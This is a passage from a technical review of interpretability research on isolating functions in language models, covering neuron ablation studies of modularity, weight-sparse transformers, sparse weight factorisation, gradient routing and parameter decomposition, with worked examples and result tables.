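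The first measure of modularity is Jaccard overlap, which averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. The second is how much accuracy on one task falls when the neurons of another are ablated. The average drop was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains.

| Domain | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
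| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Shared vocabulary could have produced some of this grouping, since physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people. But Han and colleagues found that overlap still depended on the domain after they controlled for similarity of meaning. GPT-2, which cannot do most of the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else.

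The circuits are not completely separate. A Jaccard overlap of 3.0% means that two sets of equal size share about 6% of their members, while random sets of this size would share about 0.1%.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies removed parts of different sizes. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Removing a whole MLP block therefore removes neurons from every domain, while removing only selected neurons can leave most of the others in place. Li and Subramani's own results change in the same way when they remove neurons instead of blocks.

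Li and Subramani's neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B averaged 2,242 neurons, or 0.9% of the total, about nine times the share that Han and colleagues removed. A larger set is more likely to include neurons that every task needs. This may also help explain why removing another task's neurons reduced accuracy by about a quarter in Li and Subramani's study and by a few per cent in Han and colleagues', although the models differ greatly in size.

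The choice of ablation could also have contributed to the difference, though it is probably not the main reason. Li and Subramani set activations to zero, which destroys everything a neuron carries. Han and colleagues replaced them with the values from an altered version of the problem being tested. If the problem is 86 + 15 and the altered version is 86 + 16, neurons that register an addition problem have much the same value in both, so the replacement barely affects them. This makes damage to shared machinery hard to see. However, Han and colleagues report similar results when they used zeros or averages instead.

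The two studies also looked for functions of different sizes. Han and colleagues count damage to another task in the same domain as evidence of a module, while Li and Subramani count damage to any other task as evidence against one. Three of Li and Subramani's six tasks are multiple-choice, and two come from the same science benchmark, so some of the tasks' circuits should overlap even in a perfectly modular network.

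Both sets of results can therefore be right. A large language model can have fairly distinct sets of neurons for language and for formal reasoning, while two tasks within formal reasoning share many neurons. Han and colleagues' results do not show that the model has a separate part for addition, and the large losses they found within domains suggest that removing the addition neurons would also harm performance on related tasks.

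The results on consistency are also compatible with these populations. Han and colleagues add up each neuron's scores over all the examples of a task before choosing the top 0.1%, so they get a set of neurons for every task, even if different examples rely on different neurons in that set. Neither study ablated all neurons except the selected ones, so it remains unknown whether a domain's neurons could perform its tasks on their own.

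## Language models trained with most weights set to zero

Nothing in ordinary training keeps a language model's circuits for different tasks separate. Researchers can change the training so that separate parts form, rather than searching for them in a finished network. A team at OpenAI led by Leo Gao tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing nearly all of a transformer's weights to be zero. With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (the individual numbers that make up the residual stream). This discourages spreading one concept over many channels or using more neurons for it than necessary.

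### Keeping only the largest weights

The models learn to predict the next token, as usual. After each training step, the method keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two. If a step leaves them at 0.9, −0.1, 0.6 and −0.7, they become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The next step still adjusts every weight, including the zeros, so a weight that was set to zero can return if its absolute value becomes larger than that of a weight that was kept.

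The models start dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. At many points in the network, the method also sets all but the largest quarter of the activations to zero.

The team deliberately gave bigram prediction its own part of the model. They added a full table of scores for each next token given the current one, which feeds directly into the output. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. The sparse weights therefore don't have to learn bigram prediction, which Chang and Bergen had to search for in Pythia.

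### Twenty choices in Python

The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks to test them. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations. For example, it has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, or decide whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the OpenAI team learned a mask over nodes. A node is a single neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or one place where a component reads from or writes to a channel. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. Each node has an adjustable number between −1 and 1, and the mask keeps the node if that number is positive. As in the work of Csordás and colleagues, training adjusts these numbers to lower the error on the task, with a penalty for each node the mask keeps. The team fixed every removed node at its average activation on ordinary Python code. They looked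 for the smallest circuit with an error of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

Activation patching would have missed nodes that do the same job on both prompts of a pair. In the task about sets and strings, for example, both prompts use the same variable name, so patching would have missed the part of the model that copies it.

### Closing a string

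The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. For example, the input `print("hello` should continue with `")`. The opening parenthesis and quotation mark form a single token, `("`. At that token, the circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP, one that is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so the head looks for an opening quotation mark whatever the string contains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 1 and the keys are 0 at `print`, 6 at `("` and 0 at `hello`. The head then gives `("` a share of

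e⁶ / (e⁶ + 2) = 99.5%

of its attention. If the value there is 1, the head outputs about 1, which makes `")` more likely. If the input is `print('hello`, the key is still 6 but the value is −1. The head outputs about −1, which makes `')` more likely.

The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses only nine of them, so these parts probably have other functions too. Throughout ordinary code, one of the circuit's nodes was, as expected, positive inside double quotation marks, negative inside single ones and close to zero elsewhere. The team chose that node as a clear example, and others were less consistent.

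### Counting brackets, and miscounting them

Another task is to close a Python list with `]` or, if the list is inside another list, with `]]`. In the circuit for this task, the token for an opening bracket activates three channels. A head in layer 2 combines these into a value that is high at every opening bracket. The head's queries are close to zero, so it attends equally to all tokens and outputs the average of this value. A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query. If the average is high enough, this head makes `]]` more likely. Otherwise, it attends to the attention sink and contributes nothing.

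The average depends on both the number of brackets and the length of the text. If each opening bracket counts as 1, a simple list with one bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two in ten averages 0.2. With a threshold of 0.15, the model would close both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.1, and the model should wrongly choose `]`. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake, because it raises the average for a simple list.

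The OpenAI team found both failures. The error on long lists occurred in the full model and also in dense models of similar ability. The account of the circuit correctly predicted mistakes on inputs that the search had not used, which is strong evidence for that account.

The account is still a simplification, because the team deleted some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. For example, attention in layer 3 largely repeats the counting done in layer 2. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day.

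### Smaller circuits, and doubts about them

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The sparse circuits were sufficient for their tasks, since they reached the target error with every other node fixed at its average value. They were also necessary, because removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damaged performance on its task. The team did not report how removing one task's circuit affected the other 19 tasks, so these tests do not show that each circuit affects only its own task. The best evidence for such specificity is still Sheng and Fu's model of logical proofs, in which removing bridge nodes did not harm performance on the simpler tasks.

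Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense model for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name and for a simplified form of indirect object identification. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

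Drori then trained a mask on a nonsense task: outputting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model in its original training, so training the mask probably assembled the rule from unrelated parts.

The search can also find the wrong mechanism for a real task. In one task, the model should complete prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The examples Drori used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not fit the second name. The full model did not rely on this shortcut, since it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target error, but many of the resulting circuits failed almost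 completely on pairs of names with the same gender.

These results weaken the evidence for sufficiency, but they do not apply fully to the OpenAI circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits. When removed nodes were set to their average values instead, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes, and Drori suspects those circuits may be more faithful to the model. Drori attributes the problems to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself separates functions. The criticism applies less to the bracket circuit, because the failure predicted from it on long lists appeared in the unpruned model.

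### Describing one weight at a time

Another test of sparse training checks whether individual weights have recognisable roles, without choosing a task or learning a mask. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight to zero at a time and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these passages to a language model, which wrote short Python functions meant to identify where the weight matters. One function might pick out verbs of speech.

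To test a function, they kept the weight active only where the function applied and computed

recovery = 1 − (E₁ − E) / (E₀ − E).

E is the full model's error, E₀ is the error with the weight removed everywhere, and E₁ is the error with the weight active only at the chosen positions. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002, recovery is 0.8. A reverse test keeps the weight active everywhere except the chosen positions. A description passes if recovery is at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the reverse test, and if the function applies to no more than half of all positions. The table shows how many nonzero weights had descriptions that passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

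| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparse training made reliable descriptions about six times as common, but roughly nine in ten nonzero weights in the sparse model still lacked one. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

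### Why zeros do not save computation

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware for this performs about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered irregularly through a matrix do not form solid blocks, so it is usually faster to multiply all the zeros as well, even though they contribute nothing to the result. Training also has to calculate adjustments for the weights set to zero, since any of them might become nonzero again.

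The OpenAI team suggest several ways to reduce this inefficiency, but they expect that weight-sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the inefficiency "a terrible cost" and says that having to train a new model is a downside the team accepts in return for very clean circuits.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions. But the team has not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. Training for longer improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

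### Bridges to a dense model

Since training a large sparse model is impractical, the team also tried using a small one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges placed before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back. (These bridges are unrelated to Sheng and Fu's bridge nodes.)

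Besides predicting the next token, the sparse model and its bridges must meet two conditions. The translated activations must be close to the real ones. When either model processes the text up to some layer and the other runs the remaining layers, the predictions must also be nearly the same as those of the dense model alone.

A researcher can then find a node in the sparse model, change its activation, and translate the change into the dense model. The team did this with a channel that records the type of quotation mark. When a string began with a double quotation mark, the translated change made the dense model much more likely to close it with a single quotation mark. A similar edit made the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" more like one beginning with "while", though the effect was weaker.

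These are two examples in a four-layer model. Like the maps for relations such as capitals, a bridge shows that a direction in the dense model's activations affects a behaviour, but it does not identify a set of dense weights to cut out or train.

### Sparse factors of existing weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the weights of an existing model. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist largely of zeros. The input first passes through A, which produces a list of intermediate numbers, and then through B. Each intermediate number is a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. If h is the input, unit i computes zᵢ = h · (column i of A), and the output is

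hW ≈ z₁ × (row 1 of B) + z₂ × (row 2 of B) + ...

Fixing one zᵢ at its average removes that unit's contribution without changing the other terms. This makes it easy to test whether a set of units is sufficient or necessary. The method chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Bushnaq and colleagues also split existing weights into simple parts, but their method needs longer training.

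When Yan and colleagues replaced a single matrix, they matched the accuracy of other replacement methods with less than 1% as much data. The resulting circuits passed the same tests of sufficiency and necessity with fewer edges, including in a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. Exact factorisations without zeros needed more edges, so the advantage came from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix in two.

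Replacing one matrix requires no retraining, but replacing many does, because small errors accumulate from layer to layer. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and then adjusted the nonzero values by further training. This lowered the model's error from 3.90 to 3.44 nats. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 nats, but it used 2.88 billion tokens of text, compared with 20.6 million for the replacement.

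This comparison leaves out the original training of GPT-2, which is reasonable only for a model that already exists. Both versions kept about a third as many weights as the original matrices, so they were far denser than OpenAI's sparsest models. On two of the four tasks, the two versions had circuits of similar quality. On the other two, removing the circuits damaged the factorised model but did little or no damage to the sparse model trained from scratch.

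Evidence on specificity is limited. In one test, Yan and colleagues used a unit to edit the original GPT-2 so that it favoured "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". The edit barely changed the model's predictions on seven unrelated prompts. They also found that some units interact, and caution against treating every unit as independent.

### Penalising connections between groups

Training can also encourage separation without setting most weights to zero. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the neurons in a layer into equal groups before training, then penalise connections between the groups. Their measure of separation is

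C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights).

If a layer has one weight of 3 within a group and one weight of 1 between groups, C is 9/10. Training minimises the usual error minus λC, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty does not shrink the connections inside each group, unlike a group lasso, which pushes whole groups of weights towards zero.

In a network trained normally on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the clustering method's best division into two groups had a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. When a network was trained with the penalty and divided into four groups, some groups specialised in particular classes. One was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for recognising trucks. The circuits for each class were on average 61% larger in a network trained without the penalty.

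Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with the penalty on part of its MLP weights. For about 1% of the test examples, none of the four groups could give the correct answer alone, compared with about 30% without the penalty. But a group that can work alone does not necessarily have a specific function, because the penalty does not determine what each group learns. For example, the group that recognised ships also helped with aeroplanes and birds.

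### Choosing which data trains which part

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets researchers decide what each part of a network learns. Every example passes through the network normally but can change only certain parts of it. In ordinary training, the gradient flows backwards through the network and determines how each weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies this gradient by a mask that depends on the example. Where the mask is 0, the example has no influence on the weights behind that point.

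In a small test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, and added a penalty on large values. They then trained a new network to reconstruct all the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same image every time.

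Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 303 million weights in which training on the word "California" could change only the weights that write to one channel in layers 6 to 18. After training, that channel was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted those words in this way. They call this absorption, meaning that a part of the network that learns from a few labelled examples also takes over related material.

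Absorption helps when the aim is to remove an ability and nobody can label every example of it. Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to a model trained on children's stories, and routed words from stories about forests and trees to those neurons. They then deleted the neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed the ability more effectively than training without the labelled stories. But absorption also makes a part less specific, so trying to delete only what the model knows about California would probably damage what it knows about Oregon as well.

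### The effect on training costs

Isolating functions saves money only if the large network yields enough of them to justify the cost of training it. Weight-sparse training multiplies that cost by at least 100, so the network would have to yield at least 100 times as many useful functions to keep the cost per function the same. The smaller circuits do not offset this increase. Finding them is also expensive. The OpenAI team ran 256 pruning attempts for every combination of model and task to find good settings. By comparison, training a small network directly to match quotation marks would cost almost nothing.

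The other two training methods add much less computation to training. For a matrix with n rows and n columns, the penalty on connections between groups takes about n² operations per training step, roughly what the matrix needs to process a single token. Gradient routing adds only the masks and, in some cases, a few extra neurons. But neither method reduces the computation needed to train one function, because every example still passes through the whole network.

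Gradient routing could save computation for a developer who wants two versions of a model, one with a certain ability and one without it. Filtering the training data requires a separate training run for each version. With routing, the developer could train the model once, then delete the routed neurons and briefly retrain the rest to get the version without the ability.

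## Splitting a language model's weights into simple components

Weight-sparse training produces clean parts, but it requires a new model that takes a lot of compute. Parameter decomposition divides the weights of a dense model that is already trained. A mask keeps or deletes each weight as a whole, so if two functions share a weight, deleting it harms both. Parameter decomposition can split the weight between them. If its value is 0.7, one function might account for 0.5 and the other for 0.2.

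### Four requirements

Suppose we write all of a network's weights as one long list, θ. A parameter component is another list of the same length, and the components add up to the original:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + ...

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but together they can form a single component. Removing that component should change the output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise.

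There are endless ways to write a list of numbers as a sum, and most of them mean nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues, who applied the idea to a small but complete language model, therefore set four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Any set of components that includes the needed ones gives the same output as the whole network.
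- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the third requirement, the method could return meaningless components. Someone could invent a separate component for each sentence in the training text, chosen to reproduce the network's output on that sentence, and then add one last component to make the sum correct. Each sentence would need only one component, but the collection would be a lookup table that someone could build without examining the network's weights. The third requirement excludes this collection because each component would have to keep working with any of the others switched on, and they would interfere with each other.

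The fourth requirement rules out calling the whole network one big component.

### Three components in two dimensions

To keep components simple, the newer methods build them from rank-one matrices. They write each weight matrix W in the network as

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + ...

Like one unit in Yan and colleagues' factorised matrices, each term takes the dot product of a read vector V with the input x, multiplies a write vector U by the result, and adds the scaled vector to the output.

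The toy network that stores three features in two dimensions is a convenient example. Its matrix has the rows (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87), and it splits into three components:

| Component | Read vector V | Write vector U | Rows of UVᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, −0.5, 0) and (0, 0.87, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0, −0.5) and (0, 0, −0.87) |

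The three matrices add up to W. If only the second feature is present, the input is (0, 1, 0). The read vectors give 0, 1 and 0, so only component 2 adds anything to the output.

The network then rebuilds the features using the transpose of the same matrix. If we delete component 1 from both steps, the first feature alone produces 0, 0, 0, but the second alone still produces the correct output, 0, 1, 0, and the third still produces 0, 0, 1. Deleting a component removes exactly one feature, whereas deleting either coordinate of this network harmed at least two. This is possible because there can be more components than dimensions. Braun and colleagues recovered components of this kind, one per feature, from a trained network of the same design.

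In a real model, one mechanism may need several rank-one pieces in different matrices. The developers call a single piece a subcomponent and have a procedure for grouping pieces that act together. They rarely needed the procedure because most pieces made sense individually, so this section uses "component" for both single pieces and groups.

### From attributions to random ablations

Earlier methods mostly split up a network's activations, which left it unclear how the weights computed them. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, splits the weights into components instead. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, much as attribution patching does for heads and neurons. It then runs the network using only the sum of the k components with the highest estimates as its weights. Training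 adjusts the components so that this reduced network reproduces the original output, while all the components still add up to the original weights. A further penalty favors components that have low rank and span few layers.

The method worked on three toy networks whose mechanisms were known, but it could not scale to much larger ones. Each component was as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a model with 67 million weights would take 670 billion numbers. The researcher also had to guess k in advance, and the method found the right answer only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing part of a network.

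In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both the large components and the gradients. A rank-one piece of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. To decide which pieces an input needs, they trained small additional networks to predict each piece's causal importance, g, a number between 0 (the piece can go) and 1 (it must stay). They then multiplied each piece by

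m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is always 1. If g is 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, m is 0.6.

Training penalises high values of g while keeping the output close to the original under these random ablations. The penalty lowers g for pieces that aren't needed, but if g is too low for a needed piece, ablating that piece moves the output away from the original. Researchers therefore don't have to choose k. The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms in the three earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where the attribution-based method had failed in practice.

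### Ablations chosen to do harm

Random ablations mostly test the average case, which can hide serious errors. Suppose the importance values mark 200 components as unneeded for some input, but 100 of them each add 1 to a token's score and the other 100 each subtract 1. Removing all 200 leaves the score unchanged, and ablating each by a random amount typically shifts it by only about 4, because most of the changes cancel. But deliberately removing only the 100 that subtract raises the score by 100, which shows how much these components can affect the output.

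Bushnaq and colleagues encountered this problem when they moved from toy networks to language models. Among the components that the stochastic method had marked as unneeded, they found combinations whose removal made the model's predictions worse than random guessing. Their adversarial parameter decomposition, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in April 2026, adds such combinations to the training. At each step, an optimiser changes the values of r to make the output worse, and training then adjusts the components and importance values to limit the damage. The optimiser cannot ablate a component whose importance is 1. The method also keeps the random ablations, mainly because they stop training from stalling early on.

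Even a good decomposition cannot be expected to withstand every harmful ablation. In a network with superposition, each unused circuit contributes a little noise, which normally cancels out. An optimiser that could choose new ablations for each input could remove only the positive or only the negative noise, as in the example with 200 components, and make a good decomposition seem faulty. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts when they test a decomposition.

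The 2026 method also discourages components that do two unrelated jobs. Adding up importance values gives no reason to split such a component. If it is needed at eight positions in the text, four for each job, the total is 8 whether or not it is split. The new penalty for a component needed at n positions is n × log₂(n + 1), so splitting this component lowers the total penalty from 8 × log₂9 ≈ 25.4 to 2 × 4 × log₂5 ≈ 18.6.

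### Ten thousand components

The language model has four layers and 67 million weights, and its developers trained it on text from the Pile, a varied collection. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 components, and the finished decomposition used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each token.

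The table shows how well the model predicts text with different components in place. The last column shows how much of its original training the model needed to reach the same error.

| Weights in use | Error in nats | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded components ablated at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the needed components | 2.94 | 12% |

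The 205 components give an error of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model, which had already reached 2.94 after about an eighth of its training. The components therefore reproduce the model's general behaviour but lose much of what it learned later. Only one earlier result with this measure was available for comparison. Another team had replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse reconstruction, and the modified model performed like one given about 10% of the original training. Because the models differ so much, the comparison is only weak evidence about which method is better.

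Deliberately harmful ablations do far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the mismatch with the original predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful ablation, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded components ruins the model's predictions.

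They concede that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and that they do not know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations anyone would realistically perform. That seems a fair standard for editing the model, but it is less satisfactory for identifying which weights the model uses.

### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate an MLP block. Its hidden layer is much wider than the block's, but only a few of its units are active at each token, which encourages each unit to respond to one kind of input. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each unit write to several later layers.

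Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once and compared how much the model's error rose for a given number of active parts. The decomposition did better than both kinds of transcoder, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per block or active weights. This comparison favoured their method, because transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each block's output, while the decomposition is trained to reproduce the model's final predictions.

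Training the transcoders on the final predictions too removed the decomposition's advantage. Some of these transcoders raised the error by only about 0.2 nats, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the decomposition. However, they had learned to work with clean input from the original model. When each one instead received input containing the errors of the transcoders before it, the error rose by 2.9 to 3.5 nats. Transcoders trained on input with these errors did badly on clean input. The decomposition raised the error by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 nats on both kinds of input. The transcoders had apparently learned to fit their particular test conditions in addition to imitating the blocks they replaced.

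Transcoders also tend to split one broad feature into many narrow ones when they have more units available. The decomposition didn't do this, and used 6,500 to 7,000 components (by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000) whether the limit on components was half the original, four times the original or in between. This is evidence that the number of components depends on the model rather than on the limit the researcher chooses.

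The more basic difference for isolating a function is that a component is a piece of the model's own weights, while a transcoder unit belongs to an imitation of the model. One can therefore subtract a component from the model or change it in place.

### One function across several heads

Transcoders leave out attention, but parameter decomposition splits attention matrices the same way it splits other weight matrices. When a head's query weights and key weights are each written as a sum of components, the head's score for an earlier token is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query component and a key component.

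Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of components in the model's second layer that directs attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's six heads. One of the six puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and researchers who work with whole heads would call it a previous-token head. The pair's query component is in use at 97% of tokens and its key component at nearly all. Removing the query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been high. Removing any other query component had no noticeable effect on this behaviour.

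Cutting out the one obvious head would therefore remove only part of the function, along with whatever else the head does. The query component isn't specific to the function either. It also works with a second key component, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, to direct attention to the last boundary in the text. If there is a module for attending to recent tokens, it is the query component and the first key component together.

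Other pairs are more specialised. One query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one of its partners responds to the word "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it", mostly in one head and less in another. The pairing is crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### How the model chooses "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that preserved this prediction, first without harmful ablations and then with them.

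Without them, six components were enough, and they formed two paths. On one path, components in the first MLP block respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that the subject is female to the position of "lost". On the other, components in the third MLP block respond to "lost" as a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow. With only these six components, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. The same six also gave the right pronoun when the sentence began with "The lady".

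These six components are not the complete circuit for choosing the pronoun. When the optimiser could restore parts of the other components in the most harmful combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The full model contains many other paths that raise the probability of other words, and the six components do nothing to counteract them. Searching with harmful ablations gave a set of 150 components, but this set was also incomplete, since the worst combination still lowered the probability to 0.443.

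When a part outperforms the whole network, as these six components do, it suggests that the search has removed competing mechanisms. The 189 label-matching heads that Gao and Gao tested also exceeded the full network's margin. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier work with masks has this problem, because a mask only has to work in one configuration.

Six components are enough for someone who wants to run the function by itself on sentences like this one, since they can hold that one configuration fixed. Explaining how the model itself arrives at "her" requires all 150.

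Removing the component that writes the female information in the last layer changed the model's top prediction to "his", which is some direct evidence that the component is necessary. For "The prince lost", the larger search found 160 components, 95 of which were also in the "princess" set at the same positions. The six components that were enough for "prince" produced "his" even when the sentence was about a princess. This suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default and needs extra components to predict female ones.

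### Whether the components belong to the model

The hardest objection is that the method may impose a structure on the model instead of finding one that is already there. A simple check is to rerun the decomposition from a different random start and see whether the same components appear. Bushnaq and colleagues did this and compared each component with its closest match in the other run. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.28 for whole rank-one components and about 0.5 for their read vectors or write vectors alone. For untrained components, the corresponding scores were 0.01 and 0.13. Per-layer transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81.

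The agreement is well above chance, but too low to say that the method finds one fixed set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that there may be no such set. Training works partly because a network can reach good solutions in many ways, and a network may also have many equally faithful decompositions. They consider faithfulness more important than consistency. Their position is reasonable, but it weakens the claim to have found the model's own mechanisms, because a function isolated in one run may be divided differently in the next.

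They also admit they have no general measure of how simple a component is. They use low rank and the penalty on frequent use instead, which worked well enough in practice.

The model is small, with about a fifteenth as many weights as Pythia 1B, and the method is hard to tune. As with the penalty in learned masks, the penalty on importance must be neither too high nor too low. A new model usually requires adjusting six settings, of which the penalty on importance and two learning rates take the most work. The number of components allowed matters much less, which is an improvement on having to guess k. Bushnaq and colleagues think better optimisers and better predictions of importance would help them scale the method up. They also point out that nobody had decomposed an entire language model this way before.

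The amount of computation required may be the larger obstacle. A single transformer predicts the importance of all the components. Going by its dimensions, it has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model being decomposed. The decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the language model, so the importance network alone took about twice as much computation as that original training.

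However, one decomposition covers the entire model, while a mask covers one function. With k useful functions, both the training cost L and the search cost s are shared, and the condition for saving money becomes

(L + s)/k + r < d.

If s is 2L and each of the 10,000 components counts as a function, each function would take 0.03% as much compute as the original training. This count is generous, because a single choice of pronoun involves 150 components and none of them works outside the model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only on the kind of text that matters for a given purpose, which might take much less compute, but they have not tested this.

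### Rewriting a component by hand

If a component does one job, we should be able to change that job by changing the component. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They could not simply make "o" follow every colon, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

In the third MLP block, they found six components that respond to the first character of an emoticon and rarely to the same character elsewhere. They chose one of these, kept its read vector and replaced its write vector with the direction that makes the model predict "o". If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new matrix is

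W′ = W − (U + αu)Vᵀ.

Subtracting UVᵀ removes the old component, and subtracting αuVᵀ puts a new one in its place. The new term has a negative sign because the component's dot product V · x is negative on emoticons. If V · x is −2 and α is 3, the new component adds 6u to the stream, which strongly favours "o". Where V · x is zero, it adds nothing.

The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon. The researchers measured side effects by calculating the KL divergence between the edited and original models on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on ordinary text where the component was not needed. They compared the edit with LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. The LoRAs learned both to predict "o" and to preserve the surrounding predictions.

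| Compared with the hand edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | Smaller | Larger |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | Smaller | Smaller |

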